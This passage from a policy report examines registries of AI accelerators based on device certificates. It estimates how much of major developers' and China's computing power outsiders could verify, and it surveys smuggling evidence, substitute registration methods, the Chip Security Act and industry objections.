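The Google and Meta rows come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which breaks their chips down by maker. The Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rows are rougher, because they are based on Epoch AI's estimates of each company's share of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue. For 2025, these were about 21% for Microsoft, 9% for Amazon and 7% to 8% for Oracle. The amounts in the table are these shares of the 13.2 million H100e that NVIDIA sold outside China, with small adjustments for lower shares in some quarters and for large buyers' discounts. The five American totals add up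 to just under 70% of the world's computing power, close to Epoch AI's figure.

The AMD amounts are the least certain, because they depend on one research firm's estimate that Meta bought about half of AMD's MI300X GPUs in 2024 and Microsoft about 30%. The table leaves out Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA. It counts every NVIDIA chip outside China as having a certificate, because the exceptions, A100s, make up too little of the total to matter.

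### The chips each developer uses

The next table covers the five American developers with the most computing power, again in millions of H100e at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX has bought.

| Developer | Computing power (90% range) | Main chips | Main owners | Amount that outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | NVIDIA | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | About 1.7 (most) |
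| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | TPU | Google | At most about 0.4 (little) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Trainium2, TPU, NVIDIA | Amazon, Google | Perhaps 0.3 (some) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | NVIDIA, AMD | Meta | About 0.8 (most) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | NVIDIA | SpaceX | About 0.6 (almost all) |

Google DeepMind shares Google's chips with cloud customers and with services such as search and advertising. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity serves the cloud business. Some of that cloud capacity runs DeepMind's own Gemini models, so Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of Google's working chips at 46%, with a range of 32% to 67%. The table's figure of 0.4 million assumes that DeepMind uses the same mix of chips as Google overall. Its true share of NVIDIA GPUs is probably lower, since Google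 buys many of them to rent to customers who prefer them.

Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s and later built a cluster of 100,000. About half of Meta's computing power goes to systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see, rather than to its AI laboratory. If those systems use most of Meta's AMD GPUs, outsiders could check more than 80% of the computing power the laboratory uses.

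SpaceXAI did most of its work in two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, and Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s. Blackwells, including the GB200s, provided about 64% of the two sites' computing power and should be able to respond to identity checks with confidential computing mode off.

### OpenAI, a developer that runs on NVIDIA

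OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its chips can draw, which is enough to estimate how many of each kind it uses:

1. It had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025.
2. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's cloud companies bought NVIDIA's GPUs in the same proportions as NVIDIA sold them, with a delay of about a quarter for installation. That gives 1.48 Hoppers for each Blackwell.
3. A Hopper in a working server needs about 1,450 watts and counts as 1 H100e. A Blackwell needs about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53.
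4. A megawatt of this mix therefore provides about 945 H100e, and 1.9 gigawatts provides 1.8 million.

Epoch AI's full model, which also allows for the B300's higher power use and for errors in the disclosed figure, gives 1.74 million. A separate estimate based on the $16.3 billion OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2025 gives 1.64 million.

Some of OpenAI's older GPUs may be A100s, which a certificate-based registry couldn't include. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023. Even if all of that powered A100s that were still running two years later, they would provide only about 70,000 H100e, or 4% of OpenAI's computing power, so the registry could cover at least 96%. Blackwells supply about 63%, compared with 42% worldwide, so the chips that provide most of OpenAI's computing power could answer without a change of mode.

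OpenAI owns none of these GPUs but could still enroll them, because NVIDIA also offers its fleet software to cloud tenants. A registry might still require the owner's confirmation, since OpenAI can stop renting a GPU at any time.

OpenAI's share is likely to fall. It has signed deals for AMD GPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and Broadcom is making a custom chip for it. Epoch AI assumes that none of these chips reached a significant scale in 2025.

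### Anthropic, a developer that runs on several makers' chips

The best figure for Anthropic's capacity is 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors. OpenAI had a reason to understate a competitor's capacity, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

Epoch AI estimates that about 52% of that power went to Trainium2. At 754 H100e per megawatt, Trainium2 provided about 540,000 H100e. The other 48% went to NVIDIA GPUs and TPUs, which are more efficient and provided about 650,000 H100e. The Trainium estimate is consistent with the known capacity of Amazon's data centres. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic probably also used a site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e.

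Nobody has published how the 650,000 H100e divides between NVIDIA and Google. The share that outsiders can check depends on that division:

| NVIDIA's part of the 650,000 H100e | Share of Anthropic's computing power that outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| All | 54% |
| Half | 27% |
| A quarter | 14% |
| None | 0% |

The real ratio of OpenAI's H100e to Anthropic's is about 1.5 to one, but on an even division a registry would list about 1.7 million for OpenAI and 0.3 million for Anthropic, a ratio of more than five to one.

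In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX. Colossus 1 adds about 280,000 H100e of NVIDIA GPUs, mostly Hoppers, which raises Anthropic's checkable share. The Indiana campus gained about 200,000 H100e of Trainium in the first half of the year, which lowers it. Together, the Colossus 1 and Indiana additions would raise the share from 27% to about 36%.

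Anthropic has also ordered $21 billion worth of Google's TPU v7 chips from Broadcom. Epoch AI expects about 600,000 of them in 2026, or 1.4 million H100e, which is more computing power than Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025. Once those chips are running, the checkable share would fall to about 20%, not counting other purchases such as Anthropic's deal with CoreWeave.

Colossus 1 also shows why a registry needs to record users separately. When a different AI company began using the GPUs, their building, owner and certificates stayed the same, so their responses to a registry would not have revealed the change.

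### What Chinese developers use

Chinese developers disclose less than American ones. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. More than 40% gave no sign of the chips used to train them. The evidence on individual companies is therefore mostly news reports:

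- DeepSeek trained its V3 model only on NVIDIA GPUs. It reportedly trained V4 on NVIDIA and Huawei chips and serves it on Huawei's Ascend 950. Certificates probably cover some of its training and little of its service to users.
- Alibaba reportedly uses NVIDIA GPUs and chips from its subsidiary T-Head, so certificates cover some of its chips.
- Zhipu AI is the only notable laboratory that Ríos and colleagues found disclosing Ascend chips in its training documents. Certificates that outsiders can check cover little of its known hardware.

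Estimates for China as a whole are better. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts legal purchases and domestic chips by model and maker. The table combines these counts with the smuggling estimates in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

| Chips in mainland China at the end of 2025 | H100e | Share | Certificates that outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled NVIDIA GPUs | 660,000 | 33% | Almost all |
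| Legal NVIDIA H800 and H20 | 340,000 | 17% | All |
| Legal NVIDIA A100 and A800 | 101,000 | 5% | None at present |
| Legal AMD GPUs | 22,000 | 1% | None |
| Huawei Ascend | 701,000 | 35% | None |
| Other Chinese makers | 204,000 | 10% | None known |

About half of the computing power in mainland China is in chips with certificates that outsiders can check, but two-thirds of that half is in smuggled chips. If owners registered only legally imported GPUs, a registry would cover about 17% of the country's computing power. All of those GPUs are Hoppers, so their owners would have to change modes for each check.

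The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. The share of China's computing power with checkable certificates would be 38% at the low end and 65% at the high end, while the share for which legal owners could present certificates would fall from 21% to 11%. ChinaTalk's own median for smuggling is lower, at 452,000 H100e, partly because ChinaTalk assumes fewer Blackwells.

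Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent about 1 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The biggest uncertainty in the estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Many of the rented chips are recent NVIDIA GPUs. A registry could check them more easily than chips in China, since their owners are cloud companies that other governments can regulate. But the certificates couldn't show that a Chinese developer was using the chips, so the owner would have to disclose the customer.

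### Smuggled chips that nobody presents

An export-control office would most want to find smuggled GPUs. Nearly all of these have good device certificates, because smugglers prefer the fastest chips, which are Hoppers and Blackwells.

Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. First, it added up the cases in indictments and news reports, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100e, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. Second, it estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the amount each one sells. The first method produced an estimate of about 530,000 H100e and the second about 700,000. The agreement is some reassurance, but both methods depend on guesses about activity that the participants hide.

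Certificates would help inspectors detect copied serial numbers. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee cites an investigation by The Information, a technology news outlet, which reported that smugglers who learned of an upcoming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines. An inspector who disconnected such a server from the network and challenged each GPU to sign a nonce would find that the expected keys were missing.

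A registry can check a chip's identity only if its holder cooperates, and the buyer of a smuggled B200 has no reason to cooperate with a foreign one. Sellers inside China don't need to hide from their own government, since reselling these chips is legal there. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock figures implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considers them patchy and likely unreliable.

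A registry that recorded chips at the time of sale could still show when one stopped reporting. The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, suggests how this might help. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but NVIDIA catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Nobody has proved that they went to China. A list of certificates would let investigators identify the missing GPUs, but not locate them.

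At first, a chip's failure to respond would be weak evidence of smuggling, because many honest owners' chips would not respond either. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That would leave 4 to 8 million H100e waiting for installation, six to twelve times the median estimate for smuggling. Hoppers running with confidential computing mode off would not respond either. CoreWeave needed about three months to install its hardware in early 2025 and weeks by the end of the year, so a Blackwell that had never responded six months after delivery would justify an inspection.

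### Which companies a certificate-only registry would bind

A government safety rule could apply to every developer with more than 500,000 H100e in a registry that accepts only chips whose certificates outsiders can check. Based on figures for the end of 2025, such a rule would cover OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. It would probably miss Google DeepMind and Anthropic, although both used more computing power than Meta's laboratory or SpaceXAI.

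Companies that buy all their chips from NVIDIA would have to register a larger share of their hardware than companies that design their own. CoreWeave would have to register nearly everything, while Google, with almost six times as much computing power, would register a quarter. Smaller cloud companies probably own most of the NVIDIA GPUs that don't belong to the large buyers, and they would also have to register nearly everything.

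A registry would also cover countries unequally. Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA attributes about 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", meaning national projects in places such as Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. These projects run on NVIDIA hardware, almost all of which a registry could list. The five large American owners could list about 58% of their computing power, and China could list 17% if nobody presented smuggled chips. The two countries that design most AI chips would therefore have the most computing power outside the registry, which would make it hard to persuade other countries to join.

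The rule would also create an incentive to avoid certificates. A developer choosing between similar offers would have a reason to rent TPUs or Trainium instead of NVIDIA GPUs, and Google and Amazon would have a reason not to publish root certificates. The incentive would reverse if registration brought an advantage, such as faster export licences or a way to show that no chips had gone missing. CoreWeave could then use signatures to prove that its chips were accounted for, while Google would have to ask regulators to trust its records.

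## How chips without certificates could be registered

About 12 million of the accelerators delivered by the end of 2025 have no certificate that outsiders can check. A registry could still list them using weaker evidence. It would have the most difficulty establishing that the accelerator in a server is still the one it enrolled.

| Substitute | What it proves | Would it reveal a swapped accelerator? | Chips it suits | Rough cost |
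|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's sales and serial records | How many chips the maker sold, and to whom | No | A100, older AMD GPUs, Cambricon | A few million dollars a year in government staff |
| Certificate of the host server | That the server is still there | No, though it can make a swap harder | TPU, Trainium, Maia, AMD GPUs | Software work and a new entry after each repair |
| Identity issued by the owner | That a key the owner vouches for is still there | Only if the chip holds the key | Newer TPUs, perhaps AMD's MI350 series | Roughly $200,000 per audit |
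| Key created by a firmware update | That the chip enrolled earlier is answering | Yes, if the key can't leave the chip | A100, older AMD GPUs | One engineering project per chip family |
| Physical inspection | What was in the building that day | Only with seals and repeat visits | Any, if the owner admits inspectors | About $7 per chip, before travel |

### The maker's records

NVIDIA knows the serial numbers of its roughly one million A100s and A800s and which companies first bought them. A registry could compare NVIDIA's records with server makers' invoices and factory output. For TPUs, it could check Google's own count against Broadcom's sales records.

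Such records are useful for showing that many chips are missing, as at Megaspeed, but not for confirming that the chip in a server is the one on the invoice.

Collecting the information needed to register chips is cheap. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for a bill on tracking exported chips, estimates that the extra government work would require ten employees at $240,000 each per year, or $12 million through 2031. The CBO expects companies to have the information "readily available". The estimate covers writing rules and handling licences, so a worldwide registry would cost more.

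### The server's certificate

The certificates of Google's Titan chips, Microsoft's Cerberus chips and AMD's server processors identify the server but not the accelerators inside it.

A registry could narrow this gap by recording the accelerators' serial numbers with the server's certificate. At each check, a small program on the server would read the numbers again. The server's root of trust would sign a measurement of that program, so the owner couldn't replace it with one that reports false numbers. To hide a swap, the owner would have to make the new accelerator report the old number by altering its firmware, which secure boot should prevent, or by adding hardware between it and the processor. This is much harder than editing a driver, but the accelerator still signs nothing, and no maker documents such an arrangement.

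The method needs no new hardware. Its running cost comes from repairs, since every replaced accelerator needs a new entry.

### An identity that the owner issues

The Open Compute Project's specification lets a data centre's owner issue its own certificate for a key that a device already has. Google could do this for any TPUs that contain Caliptra, without publishing its factory certificates. If the key can't leave the chip, the owner could detect a later swap because the replacement would lack the key. If a chip has no key, the owner can only certify the server or a program on it, and would not detect a swap.

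The owner is the party under inspection and could certify keys that belong to no chip, so inspectors would have to challenge a random sample of chips on site.

At an assumed $2,000 per person-day, a 100-person-day audit, the length of NCC Group's review of Private AI Compute, would cost $200,000, or about seven cents per TPU v6e or v7 delivered by the end of 2025. The method works badly for A100s that change owners, because each new owner would have to issue the chip a new identity.

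### A key created by a firmware update

Only the maker can add a key this way, because the chips refuse firmware that it hasn't signed. Enrolment would go roughly like this:

1. The maker releases firmware that makes the chip generate a key pair and keep the private key in protected storage.
2. An inspector watches the chip produce its public key and records it.
3. The registry sends a nonce at each later check and verifies the answer with the recorded key.

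The maker could register a chip without an inspector only if it had kept a factory record of a secret in the chip, as AMD appears to have done for its server processors. A chip with no protected storage is a poor candidate for registration because the owner could copy its key.

The method suits AMD's accelerators from the MI250 to the MI325X, and possibly Nvidia's A100, which may already have a factory key. The owner's main cost is downtime. Interrupting a million A100s for an hour would cost $1 million, assuming each rents for $1 an hour. The maker's engineering cost is unknown.

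### Physical inspection

Inspection is the only one of these methods that can find undeclared chips, because an inspector can also check racks that were not declared. But it shows only what was there that day, and labels are poor evidence of what a server contains. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece, describes alleged smugglers who set up dummy servers and used hair dryers to move labels onto them. A short speed test on each server would expose a dummy. Tamper-evident seals would reveal a later swap if an inspector returned to check them.

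Inspectors don't have to check every chip. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing and inspectors check *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the registered chips are missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, and if 0.1% are missing, the same chance takes 3,000 checks. This holds only if the owner can't predict which chips will be checked or replace the missing chips before the inspectors arrive.

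A full count is more expensive. If a team of two checks 40 eight-chip servers a day for 220 days a year, checking 12 million chips would take about 340 staff-years. At $240,000 per staff-year, that is about $80 million, or $7 a chip, excluding travel. TPU servers often hold fewer than eight chips, so the actual cost is probably higher.

### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal for tracking exported chips is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The Lobby, a bill-tracking site, lists the vote as 42 to 0 on its page *Chip Security Act*. The Act's supporters then turned to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. By November the Senate's version included the Act, according to The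 Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

On 3 December Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to put the Act in the final package, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and its text was not yet public. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the wording had changed little.

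The fullest recent text is Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which one of the sponsors offered in the House in June. It would require every covered chip sent to a foreign country, or transferred within one, to have a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has diverted it. The Commerce Department could accept:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
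- regular attestations by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it still controls all the chips
- "ping-based" location checks through a trusted server
- other methods that give "significant confidence"

A trustworthy ping depends on device certificates, though the definition doesn't mention them. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a nonce and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must go there and back, so a chip that answers within *t* milliseconds is at most 100*t* kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there. Timing the reply also makes it harder to cheat by forwarding the nonce to a distant chip. If the chip can't sign, any computer near the server could answer for it.

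Commerce would have 210 days after enactment to report on possible mechanisms, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them. If the bill were enacted in December 2026, the final rules would be due in December 2027. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out that stronger mechanisms might take four years, because the first assessment of them is due after two years and Commerce then has another two to act. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random, so an owner could prepare for them.

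The committee's March text required the final rule to make companies report chips whose location they couldn't confirm, but under the June text the rule only "may include" that duty.

### Whether the Act reaches chips already sold

The location-verification requirement mostly doesn't cover chips that are already abroad. It applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad, so an A100 that has been in a Malaysian data centre since 2022 would need no mechanism unless somebody sold or moved it. Huizenga's text does let Commerce verify the location of already exported chips and record where each one is and who uses it. Such a record would be close to a registry, but keeping it is optional, and the related power to demand information from companies refers to chips "being exported", so it may not cover chips already abroad. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could help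 to verify a future treaty.

Chips inside the United States are exempt. The text doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so it doesn't oblige makers to add keys to chips that lack them.

### Which covered chips have certificates

The Act takes its list from existing export categories, mainly 3A090, which is based on a chip's speed and its speed per unit of area. The main threshold is about 30% of an H100's speed, so an A100 just qualifies. The Act excludes ordinary processors, network switches and anything not designed or marketed for data centres.

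| Chips sent abroad | Probably covered? | Could comply by certificate? | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell and Rubin data-centre GPUs | Yes | Yes, with software installed | Audit |
| NVIDIA H100, H200 and H800 | Yes | Only after a change of mode | Audit |
| NVIDIA H20 | Doubtful, since NVIDIA designed it to stay under the limits | Only after a change of mode | Audit |
| NVIDIA A100, A800 and L40S | Yes | No | Audit |
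| AMD MI250 to MI325X | Yes | No | Audit, or attestation by an American owner |
| Google TPU v6e and v7, Amazon Trainium2 | Yes, by speed | Not in a way that outsiders can check | Attestation by Google or Amazon |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 and 5090 | No, because they are gaming cards | No | None needed |

Google, Amazon and Microsoft could therefore satisfy the Act with a statement about their own chips abroad. A small cloud company in Singapore with the same number of H100s might have to install software or admit auditors. In practice, the Act cannot be enforced on Huawei's chips in China.

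### Export rules from 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, issued several related measures in 2026, and none requires a device identity.

In January the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider sales of some advanced chips to China case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Federal Register text limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before export to confirm their technical capabilities, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. A laboratory testing an H200 could also record its device certificate at almost no extra cost, but the published conditions do not require this. *November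 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May that exporters need a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, even when the data centre is elsewhere. The guidance doesn't apply to chips already delivered. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) explains that data centres that may have received such chips without a licence can keep using them until further notice.

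A 16 November rule addresses Chinese developers who rent chips abroad. According to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*, it requires a licence to send advanced accelerators to data centres that serve countries barred from buying them. Device certificates can't help enforce this, since they don't identify customers.

Two weeks later, NVIDIA made its location software compulsory for foreign "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 1% of the Hoppers and Blackwells delivered by the end of 2025, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. NVIDIA has not announced penalties or, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i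 neocloud esteri* (2026), a timetable.

### Proposals from research institutes

Researchers proposed chip registries before Congress took an interest. In October 2023 Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, in a working paper for CNAS, recommended a registry of exported AI chips and more checks on the companies that hold them. In 2024 Sastry, Heim and colleagues went further in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggesting an international registry to which makers and sellers would report every transfer, including domestic ones. Both proposals rely mainly on records, so they could cover an A100 as easily as an H100, but they would have the same weaknesses as serial numbers.

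Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, worked out the ping method in 2024. It suits chips that can sign. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University found pings cheaper than inspections or company attestations, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. The comparison would be different for A100s because they would first need a key.

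The broadest proposal, a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025, would move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. Fifty A100s or a single server with eight B200s would reach that limit. Certificates would help inspectors at those facilities, but the inspectors would have to count chips of every make.

Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans a bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before operating. Every chip would need a key, so the requirement couldn't apply to most existing chips without certificates unless their makers found a way to add one.

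### Objections and replies

The chip industry's first objection was that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA and AMD, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster replied that NVIDIA's representatives had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. NVIDIA didn't respond to requests to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA's decision two weeks later to require location software supports Foster's claim for newer GPUs, but not for chips without keys.

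NVIDIA objects, as it did during the H20 dispute, that hackers could exploit a kill switch or backdoor (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The sponsors' text doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches or anything else that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity, which answers the objection well for signed identities. But a database of where the world's most valuable chips are would attract thieves and spies.

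Makers also fear losing sales to foreign competitors. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which develop location technology, told congressional leaders that better verification would increase sales and speed up export approvals, according to an NBC report that Sputnik's Chinese-language service relayed in June 2026. The companies acknowledged that they would benefit. The sponsors made a similar argument in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 revision, that security mechanisms would allow looser controls and larger shipments. The June 2026 text calls only for Commerce to recommend such changes, so makers have no guarantee of them. However, it lets Commerce waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

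Privacy worries customers more than chipmakers. NVIDIA's service collects data on power use, temperature and configuration, far more than a registry needs. NVIDIA partly addresses this by making the program open source, so customers can inspect what it sends. Huizenga's text requires Commerce to explain how the rules would work in countries with data-protection or data-localisation laws, and to prioritize confidentiality when it designs stronger mechanisms. A registry could avoid most of the problem by accepting only a signature and a location.

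NVIDIA has also called chip diversion insignificant, "a drop in the ocean" beside China's existing capacity. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's median estimate that smuggled GPUs provide about a third of the computing power in mainland China, though the estimate's range is very wide.

### Who would have to cooperate

A registry limited to chips with certificates that outsiders can check could start with few participants. NVIDIA would have to supply its list of device certificates and keep its revocation service running. Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX held about 9.4 million H100e of NVIDIA GPUs at the end of 2025, about 70% of the computing power with checkable certificates and 46% of the world's total. Each of these companies would have to install the software on its Blackwells, let the registry's nonces through, and briefly change the mode of its Hoppers.

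The remaining 30% belongs to smaller cloud companies, national projects and Chinese buyers, including those with smuggled GPUs. Enrolling their chips would require action by the governments of the countries where the chips are, or pressure from NVIDIA, which can make enrolment a condition of sale.

All seven large owners are American. The Act would give Commerce no power over the chips they keep in the United States, so enrolling those chips would be voluntary unless Congress passed another law.
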